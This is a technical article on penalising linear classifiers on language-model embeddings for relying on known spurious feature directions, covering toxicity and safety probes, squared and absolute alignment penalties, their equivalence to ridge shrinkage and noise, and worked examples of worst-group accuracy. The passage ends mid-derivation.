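# Penalising a classifier's use of known spurious directions in language-model embeddings

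## Language-model embeddings, linear classifiers and shortcut features

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a few categories, such as toxic or acceptable, or pneumonia or some other infection. Many classifiers now have two parts. A large language model turns the text into a long vector of numbers, and a much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, uses the vector to predict the category. The small model learns to use whatever features separate the categories in its examples, sometimes including features its designer never meant it to use, such as the topic of a comment or the hospital a patient attended.

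An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. A language model reads the text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces one vector per token. To get the embedding, the designer picks a layer and takes the vector at the last token, or an average over several tokens. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged over the last eight tokens and obtained embeddings of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model.

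The small model is often a linear classifier, or probe, which gives an embedding *x* the score *w*·*x* + *b*. Here *w* is a vector with one weight for each number in the embedding, *w*·*x* is the sum of those numbers multiplied by their weights, and *b* is a constant. The sign of the score determines which of two categories the classifier predicts. Logistic regression, the most common version, converts the score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*s*). Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, chooses *w* and *b* to minimise the average loss over the training examples. The loss on each example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.

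Much of the appeal of probes is their low running cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every request to a chatbot with a second, comparably capable language model could double the bill. A probe adds almost nothing because the chatbot computes the embeddings anyway. Their work informed Google's use of probes, some of them nonlinear, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A few hundred labelled examples can be enough to train a probe.

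The same method also works for tasks other than moderation. In *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regressions on the embeddings of Mistral-7B, a small open model, for three tasks. One classifier detected toxic requests, one predicted which of two chatbot conversations people would prefer (a reward model, which developers use to train chatbots), and one diagnosed respiratory disease from conversations between patients and doctors. Even the simplest version of these classifiers averaged 56.7% on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 46.8% when Mistral-7B was asked for the answer directly. A stronger model might well close that gap, but asking it directly would still cost more than using a classifier.

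### Features as directions

A feature is any property that a text can have or lack: an insult, a mention of a religion, the use of Italian. To call a feature a direction is to say that embeddings move along roughly the same line whenever the feature changes. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, writes the idea as a sum:

*x* = *Tu* + *Nv* + ε

Here *T* is 1 if the text has the feature that the classifier should detect and 0 if it does not, *N* is the same for an unwanted feature, *u* and *v* are the two features' directions, and ε is everything else in the text. The classifier's score for this *x* is *T*(*w*·*u*) + *N*(*w*·*v*) + *w*·ε + *b*. If *N* changes from 0 to 1 and the rest stays fixed, the score changes by exactly *w*·*v*. This change is the classifier's reliance on the unwanted feature, and it is zero when *w* is perpendicular to *v*, even if the embedding clearly encodes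 that feature. Real embeddings follow the equation only approximately, and some features may lie along a curve instead of a line.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate even when only one relies on an unwanted feature. Klein illustrates this with two scores, *T* and *T* + α*N*, where α is between 0 and 1. *T* is 1 if a text has the target feature and 0 if not, and *N* is the same for the unwanted feature. If α = ½, texts without the target feature score 0 or ½ on the second scale and texts with it score 1 or 1½, so a threshold of ¾ separates them perfectly. The first score also separates them perfectly, but only the second changes with the unwanted feature.

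Linear probes with similar accuracy can differ in how much they rely on a shortcut feature. Klein trained probes to distinguish biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses, using data in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. On one language model, 65 probes came within 0.01 of the best probe's accuracy. Changing only the subject's gender in a biography shifted their scores by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses. When Klein balanced gender across the two occupations in the training data, the net shift among the most accurate probes fell to 8% or less.

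Before embeddings, a classifier's input was typically a table of hand-built features, with one column for the count of each word or for each recorded fact about a patient. Designers could delete the column for an unwanted feature, such as the appointment date. This guaranteed that the classifier had no direct access to the feature, but it could still get the same information from other columns. Wu and colleagues note that a job recommender without a gender column can still pick up gender from the first name Alice.

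An embedding has no single column for the unwanted feature. A language model represents far more features than its embedding has coordinates, so each feature is spread over many coordinates that it shares with other features. Deleting one coordinate would slightly damage many features and leave the unwanted one almost intact. The closest equivalent to a column is the direction *v*, which combines all the coordinates in fixed proportions, but the designer has no ready-made list of such directions.

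### Shortcuts and worst-group accuracy

Suppose that moderators label a sample of comments as toxic or acceptable, and that most of the sampled comments that mention Muslims happen to be abusive. A linear classifier can reduce its loss by putting weight on the direction for insults and threats, on the direction for mentions of Muslims, or on both. Insults are a core feature because they bear on the label for the reason the designer intends. The mention of Muslims is a shortcut, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably where the classifier will be used. The ordinary loss does not distinguish between the two, so training uses each to the extent that it reduces the loss, and tends to favour the shortcut when the shortcut accounts for more of the variation among embeddings.

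A shortcut feature can cause errors after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the classifier is later used on. On a forum where people ask when the mosque opens on Fridays, a toxicity classifier that gives weight to the topic of Islam is more likely to label these harmless questions toxic. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on where the classifier is used as well as on the training data.

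Average accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. For example, a test set of 1,000 comments might contain 450 toxic comments that mention Muslims, 450 acceptable comments that do not, and 50 of each remaining combination. A classifier that predicts toxicity from the mention alone would be right 90% of the time but wrong about every acceptable comment that mentions Muslims. Researchers therefore split the test data into groups by label and shortcut value and report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses this measure and reports that models relying on core features have more even accuracy across the groups.

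Real toxicity classifiers show large gaps between average and worst-group accuracy. CivilComments is a public collection of online comments labelled with the identities each one mentions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on this data. They trained the whole network rather than a linear probe, and it reached 92.6% accuracy on average but 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups (two labels times eight identities). On the same data, a classifier examined in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) was least accurate on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, at 44.0%.

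Poor performance on a group can be a sign of a shortcut but doesn't prove one, since some groups may contain harder or more disputed comments. Klein's linear toxicity probes give more direct evidence. When 90% of the training comments either were toxic and mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people, or were harmless and did not, the most accurate probes usually rated a harmless comment with such a mention as more toxic than a toxic comment without one. Klein created that correlation by resampling the data, so the result shows how a strong correlation affects a probe but gives little evidence of how often one arises.

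### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes for malicious prompts have a similar record. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training. On two collections of malicious prompts not used in training, accuracy ranged from zero to 43%, so the probes classified most of the attacks as harmless. The same kind of probe flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Tsatsos's probes made this mistake less often, but they still flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

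One likely shortcut here is the source of the text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. Many of them contained only one of the two classes, so any feature that identified the dataset also predicted the label. A linear probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random benign one, was 0.996 on test prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 when Fomin tested each dataset on a probe trained without it. How much of the gap comes from dataset identity and how much from new kinds of attack is still an open question.

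In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) asked whether embeddings encode how well a learner writes, regardless of the language. They used 6,049 learner texts from nine corpora in seven languages. Each text had a level on the Common European Framework of Reference, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2, and they merged the two highest levels. They computed embeddings with seven models of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters and trained five kinds of probe, three linear and two nonlinear, on every fifth layer.

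They tested the probes in two ways. In the first, they mixed all the corpora and held back 20% of the texts. In the second, they left one whole corpus out of training, tested on that corpus, and repeated this for each of the nine. They scored the predictions by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with the human levels that penalises large errors more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ

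*O*ᵢⱼ is the number of texts with human level *i* and predicted level *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if the predictions kept their overall frequencies but were unrelated to the human levels. The penalty is 1 for mistaking A1 for A2 and 9 for mistaking it for B2, which is three levels up. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Averaged over all the probes, kappa fell by about 35%, from 0.587 on familiar corpora to 0.379 on new ones. The paper reports a fall of 37.9%, which doesn't match its own averages. Kappa also fell with larger models and with nonlinear probes. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also trained a crude baseline on only text length, average sentence length and average word length, which scored 0.446 on familiar corpora and 0.336 on new ones. The probes' lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what the embeddings had added did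 not carry over to new corpora.

The authors suspect that the probes used language and topic as cues to level. Of the 806 Italian texts, 804 are at level B1 or below. Of the 488 texts in one English corpus, all of them answers to the same essay question, 487 are at B1 or above. A probe that responds to Italian, or to that question, can therefore narrow down a text's level in familiar corpora, but these cues don't help it with an unseen corpus in Estonian.

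The study did not test this explanation by removing either cue, and other causes probably contribute. The corpora assign levels in different ways: some average the marks of several raters, one uses the course the learner was attending, and another ranks texts by pairwise comparison. The baseline, which has no access to topic, also performed worse. Kappa also tends to be lower on a corpus whose texts span few levels.

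Some failures on new data are not caused by shortcuts. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order and translation, then trained new probes on the altered text. Although these probes were trained and tested on the same kind of text, they separated true from false less well than probes trained on the original statements. The alterations had made the embeddings themselves less informative, and no choice of classifier weights can recover a core feature that is missing from the embedding.

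When the core feature can still be read from the embedding but the classifier relies on something else, the designer should intervene on the classifier's weights. This requires knowing the unwanted directions, which can come from labelled examples or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned list. Wu and colleagues' version of this remedy adds an alignment penalty, β(|*w*·*v*₁| + … + |*w*·*v*ₖ|), to the ordinary training loss. The penalty grows as the weight vector *w* lines up with the unwanted directions *v*₁ to *v*ₖ, and the designer sets its strength through β.

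## The alignment penalty and what it does to the weights

Wu and colleagues add up the absolute values of the inner products. Most related methods square them instead, which makes the effect on the weights easier to work out. With squares, training minimises

L(*w*, *b*) + λ‖*V*ᵀ*w*‖²

Here L is the ordinary training loss, *V* is a matrix whose columns are the unwanted directions *v*₁ to *v*ₖ, and ‖*V*ᵀ*w*‖² equals (*w*·*v*₁)² + … + (*w*·*v*ₖ)². The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Training adjusts *w* and *b* and leaves the directions fixed.

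Since *w*·*v* is the change in the score when the feature changes, the penalty grows with the square of the classifier's reliance on the feature. For a single direction *v*, its gradient is 2λ(*w*·*v*)*v*. At each step of gradient descent, the penalty therefore shrinks the component of *w* along *v* a little and leaves the components perpendicular to *v* unchanged. The gradient of the loss works against this as long as the shortcut helps to predict the training labels, and training settles where the two gradients balance.

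The penalty also depends on the length of *v*, because doubling that length quadruples (*w*·*v*)². *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scales its directions to length 1, so that λ sets the same penalty strength for every feature. The rest of this section also uses directions of length 1.

The idea predates its use on language-model embeddings. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (Scutari, Panero and Proissl, 2021) used tables in which sensitive attributes such as gender had their own columns, and penalised only the squared weights of those columns. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) applied the penalty inside image-recognition networks, where a feature is a direction *v* instead of a column. It penalised (∇*s*·*v*)², where ∇*s* is the gradient of the network's score with respect to its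 internal activations. The gradient of a linear score *w*·*x* + *b* is *w*, so the penalty becomes (*w*·*v*)².

### Absolute values, cosines and several classes

The absolute-value penalty β|*w*·*v*| differs from the squared penalty mainly near zero, where its gradient stays the same size while the squared penalty's gradient shrinks with *w*·*v*. At a finite strength, the absolute-value penalty can therefore bring the reliance to exactly zero, while the squared penalty usually leaves a remainder. With many directions, the absolute-value penalty tends to remove reliance on some features entirely and leave some on others, while the squared penalty reduces the largest reliances most and leaves a little of each.

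With either version, a very long list of directions can be a problem. Mistral-7B's embeddings have 4,096 numbers, so 4,096 linearly independent directions span the space. The only weight vector perpendicular to all of them is *w* = 0, which gives every text the same score. Wu and colleagues' sparse autoencoder has 65,536 latents, so a list drawn from it could include that many independent directions. A moderate penalty would still leave a working classifier in that case, but an extremely strong penalty would not.

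A third version penalises the squared cosine of the angle between *w* and *v*:

(*w*·*v*)² / (‖*w*‖²‖*v*‖²)

The penalty divides by ‖*w*‖² because a classifier could otherwise lower (*w*·*v*)² without changing any prediction. Halving both *w* and *b* halves every score without changing its sign, and reduces (*w*·*v*)² to a quarter. The squared cosine stays the same, so only a change in the direction of *w* can reduce it. The drawback is that the squared cosine makes the objective non-convex. The logistic loss and (*w*·*v*)² are both convex, so gradient descent on their sum cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, but with the squared cosine it might.

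*BiasFlow* (2026) includes a squared-cosine penalty among its variants, but applies it to the network that produces the embeddings. The cosine is between the difference in class means and the difference in means between examples with and without the shortcut. According to the paper, this penalty may suppress useful features. When the shortcut and label are correlated, the shortcut's difference in means contains part of the difference between the classes, so the penalty also acts on that part.

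An angle also treats all directions in the embedding space alike, although embeddings vary far more along some than along others. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, correct for this with Σ, the covariance matrix of the embeddings. For a single weight vector, their term simplifies to

(*w*·*v*) / √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*)

The penalty is divided by the standard deviation of the classifier's scores, so it measures reliance in those units. It is not squared or taken as an absolute value, so it can be negative, and on its own it would reward a classifier for using the shortcut in reverse. The training objective combines it with a reward for aligning with the core feature and a loss that concentrates on the worst group.

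On four image datasets, this combination had a worst-group accuracy 0.5 to 12.6 percentage points higher than that of GroupDRO, a standard method that trains on the worst-group loss. The comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, because the method also rewarded core alignment and changed the embeddings.

A classifier with more than two classes has one weight vector *w*ₖ per class, and a feature that raises every class's score equally does not change the prediction. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, therefore penalise the squared difference between each class's *w*ₖ·*v* and the average over the classes. With two classes, the prediction depends only on *w* = *w*₁ − *w*₂, and their penalty is proportional to (*w*·*v*)². Dreyer and colleagues can also apply their penalty to a single class, so the others can still use a feature that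 is legitimate for them.

### Combined with a ridge penalty

Designers often add a ridge penalty, μ‖*w*‖², which discourages large weights in every direction. When both penalties are used, the alignment penalty has the same effect as shrinking the embeddings along *v* before training.

To see why, split the weights into a part along *v* and a remainder *u* that is perpendicular to it: *w* = *u* + *av*, where *a* = *w*·*v*. Then ‖*w*‖² = ‖*u*‖² + *a*², and the two penalties add up to

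μ‖*w*‖² + λ(*w*·*v*)² = μ‖*u*‖² + (μ + λ)*a*²

A weight along *v* thus costs (μ + λ)/μ times as much as the same weight in any other direction. Now let *c* = √(μ/(μ + λ)) and write *a* as *ca*′. The total penalty becomes μ(‖*u*‖² + *a*′²), which is an ordinary ridge penalty on the weight vector *u* + *a*′*v*. The score becomes

*u*·*x* + *a*′*c*(*v*·*x*) + *b*

This is the score that *u* + *a*′*v* gives to an embedding whose component along *v* has shrunk by the factor *c*. Training with both penalties on the original embeddings therefore produces the same scores as training with the ridge penalty alone on the shrunken ones.

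The component along *v* shrinks to half its size when λ is three times μ, and to a tenth when λ is 99 times μ. As λ grows without limit, *c* goes to zero and training proceeds as it would with the direction removed from every embedding. If there are several perpendicular directions, the same factor applies to the component along each. Components shrink more where directions overlap, and listing a direction twice doubles its λ.

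A designer can therefore shrink the embeddings along *v* and run any standard ridge or logistic regression on them, without writing a new training objective. The designer then has to shrink the embeddings of new texts in the same way before classifying them.

A classifier can still use a feature after it has been shrunk. If the component along *v* is a tenth of its former size, a weight ten times as large restores its influence on the score, but the ridge penalty on that weight is a hundred times as large. Whether training produces such a large weight depends on how much the shortcut improves the fit, so the same λ can nearly eliminate a weak shortcut but leave much of a strong one.

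### Equivalence to noise along the direction

For squared loss, the penalty is also equivalent to adding random noise during training. Squared loss codes the two labels as *y* = 1 and *y* = −1 and charges the squared difference between score and label. Suppose that training adds ξ*v* to an embedding every time it uses one, where ξ is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance σ². If *r* = *w*·*x* + *b* − *y* is the error without noise, the squared error with noise is

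(*r* + ξ(*w*·*v*))² = *r*² + 2*r*ξ(*w*·*v*) + ξ²(*w*·*v*)²

The middle term averages to zero, because ξ has mean zero and does not depend on the example. The last term averages to σ²(*w*·*v*)². Training on noisy embeddings thus minimises the ordinary squared loss plus an alignment penalty with λ = σ². Fel and colleagues get λ = σ²/2 because they put a factor of ½ in front of the squared loss. The noise makes an embedding's position along *v* a less reliable guide to the label, so the best classifier gives it less weight.

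This is a special case of a result in Bishop's *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). Bishop showed that adding small, equal noise to all the inputs of a neural network during training amounts to penalising the squared derivatives of the network's outputs. The derivation discards higher-order terms, so it is accurate only for small noise. A linear classifier has no such terms, and the equivalence holds for noise of any size. Equal noise in every direction gives the ridge penalty, and noise along *v* alone gives the alignment penalty.

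For logistic regression the equivalence is only approximate. Bishop's formula for the logistic loss, applied to a linear classifier with noise along *v*, gives the penalty

½σ²(*w*·*v*)² × the average of *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to one of the labels. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Noise therefore restrains reliance mainly through the uncertain examples, and its effect weakens as the classifier becomes more confident. An explicit penalty does not weaken in this way.

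Adding the same vector τ*v* to every embedding achieves nothing, as Fel and colleagues point out, because the constant *b* can absorb the shift. Replacing each embedding's component along *v* with that of a randomly chosen other example has a stronger effect than adding noise. The new component contains no information about the label, so under squared loss the best weight along *v* is exactly zero.

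Fel and colleagues also compare seven measures of how much a classifier's score depends on *v*, including the score's gradient and how much the score changes when noise is added or components are swapped between examples. For a linear classifier, the average square of each measure is (*w*·*v*)² times a constant: 1 for the gradient, σ² for noise and twice the variance of *v*·*x* for swapping. Penalising one measure instead of another therefore only rescales λ, although the choice can matter a great deal for nonlinear classifiers.

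### When any strength is enough

Fel and colleagues prove that even a tiny penalty can remove all reliance on *v* in linear classifiers on fixed embeddings that vary along *v*.

**Proposition.** Suppose that at least one classifier that minimises the training loss L has *w*·*v* = 0. Then for every λ > 0, the classifiers that minimise L + λ(*w*·*v*)² are exactly those that minimise L and have *w*·*v* = 0.

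**Proof.** Let *m* be the lowest possible loss, and take a classifier that reaches it with *w*·*v* = 0. Its penalty is zero, so its penalised loss is *m*. No classifier can have a penalised loss below *m*, because the loss is at least *m* and the penalty is never negative. The minimum is therefore *m*. A classifier reaches it only if its loss is *m* and its penalty is zero, and any classifier that meets both conditions does reach it. ∎

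The proof uses only the facts that the penalty is never negative and that it is zero only when *w*·*v* = 0, so it also works for the absolute-value version.

The proposition matters most under perfect confounding, when the shortcut and the label agree in every training example. Suppose each embedding has two coordinates, a core feature and a shortcut, both equal to *y* throughout training. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the labels perfectly, so the loss does not favour the core feature. Gradient descent from zero ends at (½, ½). When the features disagree on a new text, this classifier's score is zero, which favours neither class. With any λ > 0, the unique best weights are (1, 0). This choice comes from the designer's knowledge of which direction is unwanted, because both features fit the labels equally well.

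Fel and colleagues tested this case on images of birds. All 2,066 training images showed waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. The researchers estimated the background direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and trained classifiers on fixed embeddings from the image model DINOv2. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy came close to that of classifiers trained on balanced data.

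Results on text are weaker. Păduraru and colleagues removed the minority groups from CivilComments and trained linear probes on text embeddings. Worst-group accuracy was 18.6% with ordinary training and 18.7% with GroupDRO, which had no minority groups to learn from. Penalising the concepts their method identified as shortcuts raised it to 31.3%, while penalising randomly chosen unrelated concepts gave only 19.1%, so the choice of directions mattered. Even with the shortcut penalty, the probe misclassified more than two-thirds of the worst group.

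The directions may account for part of the difference between these two experiments. Păduraru and colleagues used the embedding of a word or phrase that names the concept, which may differ from the direction in which comments' embeddings move when the concept appears. On their version of the bird task, also without counterexamples, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 43.2% to 57.9%, well short of what Fel and colleagues achieved. The two teams also used different embedding models and penalty strengths, so the comparison cannot show whether the directions contributed to the difference.

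The proposition's condition concerns the fit to the training sample and is often easy to meet. With a few hundred examples and several thousand numbers per embedding, some classifier perpendicular to *v* will almost always fit the training labels perfectly. That guarantees a solution with no weight along *v*, but the solution may fit noise or use another direction that carries the same shortcut, instead of using the core feature.

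A ridge penalty also weakens the guarantee. With two identical features, the ridge penalty alone favours equal weights, so the best classifier under loss plus ridge does not ignore the shortcut. Adding the alignment penalty makes the shortcut's weight μ/(μ + λ) times the core feature's, which is small only if λ is much larger than μ. Without a ridge penalty, logistic loss on perfectly separable data has no minimum, because larger weights always lower it. The proof then applies in the limit, and *w*·*v* goes to zero as the penalised loss approaches its infimum.

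### When the shortcut carries extra information

The condition fails when the shortcut helps predict the training labels better than the rest of the embedding can alone. Every classifier that ignores *v* then has a higher training loss than the best classifier, and the squared penalty at a finite λ only reduces reliance on *v* in exchange for lower accuracy on the training distribution.

A small example shows the size of the trade-off. The label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is *y* plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The shortcut equals *y* in 90% of cases and −*y* in the other 10%. Training chooses a core weight *w*_c and a shortcut weight *w*_s to minimise the average of (*y* − *w*·*x*)², plus λ*w*_s².

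Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

2*w*_c + 0.8*w*_s = 1
0.8*w*_c + (1 + λ)*w*_s = 0.8

The 2 is the average square of the core feature, and 0.8 is the average product of shortcut and label (0.9 − 0.1), which is also the average product of the two features. The solution is

*w*_c = (0.36 + λ)/(1.36 + 2λ)
*w*_s = 0.8/(1.36 + 2λ)

Accuracy depends only on the ratio of the weights. When the shortcut agrees with the label, the classifier is right with probability Φ(1 + *w*_s/*w*_c), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. In the worst group, where they disagree, the probability is Φ(1 − *w*_s/*w*_c). Average accuracy on the training distribution is 0.9 times the first probability plus 0.1 times the second.

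| λ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.265 | 0.588 | 11% | 91% |
| 0.37 | 0.348 | 0.381 | 46% | 93% |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.238 | 66% | 92% |
| 9 | 0.483 | 0.041 | 82% | 86% |
| ∞ | 0.500 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

Without a penalty, the classifier gives the shortcut more than twice the weight of the core feature and classifies only 11% of the worst group correctly. As λ grows, weight moves from the shortcut to the core feature. At λ = 9 accuracy is nearly equal in the two groups, and the remaining errors come almost entirely from noise in the core feature, which no choice of weights can remove. By the noise equivalence, λ = 9 amounts to adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the shortcut, which is always 1 or −1.

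Park and colleagues derive a more general formula for the error in the worst group:

Φ(½(reliance on the shortcut) − ½(reliance on the core feature))

with both reliances measured in standard deviations of the score. In this example it reduces to Φ(*w*_s/*w*_c − 1), provided that the standard deviation is the one within a group. The formula shows that a classifier can also improve on its worst group by using the core feature more, which is why Park and colleagues reward core alignment as well as penalising the shortcut.

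With the absolute-value penalty, the shortcut weight is (0.8 − β)/1.36 when β is below 0.8 and exactly zero otherwise. The threshold of 0.8 is the rate at which the loss would start to fall if a classifier that ignored the shortcut began to use it. The squared penalty has no such threshold because its gradient is zero at *w*_s = 0, so it does not offset this initial fall in the loss.

The trade-off remains under perfect confounding, where the shortcut always equals *y* in training, if the core feature is noisy. Ordinary training then gives the shortcut all the weight, and the classifier is wrong whenever the shortcut and *y* later disagree. With the penalty, the weights are λ/(1 + 2λ) for the core feature and 1/(1 + 2λ) for the shortcut. At λ = 9, worst-group accuracy is 81%, almost as high as when a tenth of the training examples were counterexamples.

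### Choosing the strength

The usual way to set a number like λ is to train with several values and keep the one that does best on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training. For an alignment penalty, this tends to pick too small a value because validation data normally come from the same source as the training data. The shortcut therefore predicts the validation labels just as well, and removing it lowers validation accuracy.

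In the example, choosing λ by squared loss on validation data gives λ = 0, apart from sampling error, since that value by definition minimises the loss on the training distribution. Choosing it by validation accuracy gives about 0.37. Both values are poor choices for the worst group, with accuracies of 11% and 46%. Out of 1,000 validation examples, about 100 have a shortcut that disagrees with the label. Raising λ from 0.37 to 9 corrects about 36 of these but adds about 109 errors among the other 900. Average accuracy therefore falls, even though the classifier is much more reliable on data where the shortcut no longer holds.

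Validation works better if the designer can collect some counterexamples and label them by group. The designer can then choose λ by worst-group accuracy, or by average accuracy on a set with equally large groups. In the example, either criterion favours the largest λ available. Under perfect confounding, the original sample contains no counterexamples, so the designer has to find or write them.

Another approach is to set an acceptable level of reliance and find the smallest λ that achieves it. Scutari and colleagues do this for sensitive attributes. The user sets the largest share of the variance in the predictions that the attributes may explain, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (no limit). The method then computes the penalty that meets this limit and fits the remaining weights. In the two-feature example, a designer might require that the shortcut move the score at most a tenth as far as the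 core feature does. Then 0.8/(0.36 + λ) ≤ 0.1, so λ must be at least 7.64. At that value, worst-group accuracy is 82%. The calculation needs no counterexamples, but it depends on an accurate *v*, since a classifier can meet the limit along the wrong direction and still rely on the shortcut.

Păduraru and colleagues fixed the penalty strength at 0.1 for all their datasets. Wu and colleagues held back 20% of their training data to decide when to stop training, and reported how performance on the reward-modelling benchmark varied with β. The F1 score was at least 70.0% over a wide range of β, compared with 69.0% without the penalty, and was close to its peak for β between 0.75 and 6. The peak, 72.4% at β = 3, is also their main result for that task. This is good evidence that the exact value of β mattered little on that task, but a designer would not have these benchmark scores before deployment.

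## What kind of invariance the penalty gives

A strong enough alignment penalty makes *w*·*v* zero or close to zero. A classifier with *w*·*v* = 0 is invariant to the unwanted feature in one sense, which is easy to confuse with two other conditions.

Counterfactual invariance means that a text's score stays the same when only the unwanted feature changes. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) write *X*(*z*) for the text that would have existed if the feature had taken the value *z*. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′ and practically every text.

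Zero correlation between the score and a feature means that texts with the feature have the same average score as texts without it. This is a comparison between different texts, not between two versions of one text. Independence is stricter and requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups.

Independence given the label compares only texts that share a label. It requires toxic comments that mention Muslims to have the same distribution of scores as toxic comments that do not, and likewise for acceptable comments.

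All three have counterparts in fairness research. When the feature is a protected attribute such as gender, counterfactual invariance is called counterfactual fairness, independence is demographic parity, and independence given the label is equalized odds. A designer can check the last two on ordinary data labelled for the feature. Counterfactual invariance compares a text with an altered version that ordinary data doesn't include, so checking it directly requires edited pairs, such as Klein's biographies with the subject's gender changed.

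A linear classifier is counterfactually invariant when *w*·*v* = 0, because in Klein's equation *x* = *Tu* + *Nv* + ε, changing only the unwanted feature changes the score by exactly *w*·*v*.

This argument assumes that changing the feature moves every text's embedding along *v*. Suppose a mention of Islam shifts the embeddings of jokes and news comments in different directions. The scores of a classifier perpendicular to the average shift then change by zero on average, but the scores of individual texts can still rise or fall.

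The argument also does not depend on how often the feature and the label occur together, so *w*·*v* = 0 guarantees neither zero correlation nor independence given the label.

### A score that ignores the shortcut but correlates with it

In the two-feature example from the previous section, the core feature is the label *y* plus noise, and the shortcut agrees with *y* in 90% of cases. An infinitely strong penalty gives the weights (0.5, 0). Flipping the shortcut then has no effect on the score, but the correlation between score and shortcut is still

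(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × √2) = 0.57

Here 0.8 is the covariance of the core feature and the shortcut, and √2 is the standard deviation of the core feature. The score is correlated with the shortcut because the score depends on the core feature, which depends on the label, and the label usually agrees with the shortcut. Among examples with the same label, the core feature varies only because of noise that is independent of the shortcut, so this classifier's score is independent of the shortcut given the label.

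The correlation is zero only if 0.8*w*_c + *w*_s = 0, so the weights must be proportional to (1, −0.8). The classifier gives the shortcut a weight of the opposite sign to the core feature's, which cancels the part of the core feature that can be predicted from the shortcut.

| | Ordinary training | No reliance | Zero correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (core, shortcut) | (0.265, 0.588) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, −0.4) |
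| Change in score when the shortcut goes from −1 to 1 | 1.18 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Correlation with the shortcut | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Correlation given the label | 0.80 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy when shortcut and label agree | >99% | 84% | 58% |
| Accuracy when they disagree | 11% | 84% | 96% |
| Average accuracy | 91% | 84% | 62% |

Requiring zero correlation cuts average accuracy to 62%, and the worst group becomes the one in which the shortcut predicts the correct label. If the distribution shifts so that the shortcut is unrelated to the label, this classifier is 77% accurate, compared with 84% for the classifier that ignores the shortcut.

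Full independence is more costly still, and a better core feature would not help. Suppose that a classifier predicts *y* = 1 for the same share *r* of examples whether the shortcut is 1 or −1. The true shares are 90% and 10%. In each half of the data, the error rate is at least the difference between the predicted share and the true one, so the average error rate is at least

½(|*r* − 0.9| + |*r* − 0.1|) ≥ 0.4

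Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 60%, even if the label can be predicted perfectly from the embedding. The classifier with zero correlation slightly exceeds this limit because its predictions are not quite independent of the shortcut. It predicts *y* = 1 for 52% of examples with a shortcut value of 1 and 48% of those with a value of −1.

### Direct and indirect influence

Wu and colleagues argue that a designer should remove both the direct and the indirect influence of an unwanted feature. Deleting the feature removes only its direct influence, because other features can carry the same information. For example, the name Alice can indicate gender. An older method addresses both influences by penalising the covariance between the feature and the predictions. Wu and colleagues consider this impractical for sparse autoencoder latents, which are active on so few texts that estimating their average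 activation would take tens of thousands of examples. They instead penalise |*w*·*v*| as an approximation.

How good the approximation is follows from the equation for *x*. The covariance between the score and the unwanted feature is

Cov(*w*·*x*, *N*) = Var(*N*)(*w*·*v*) + Cov(*T*, *N*)(*w*·*u*) + Cov(*w*·ε, *N*)

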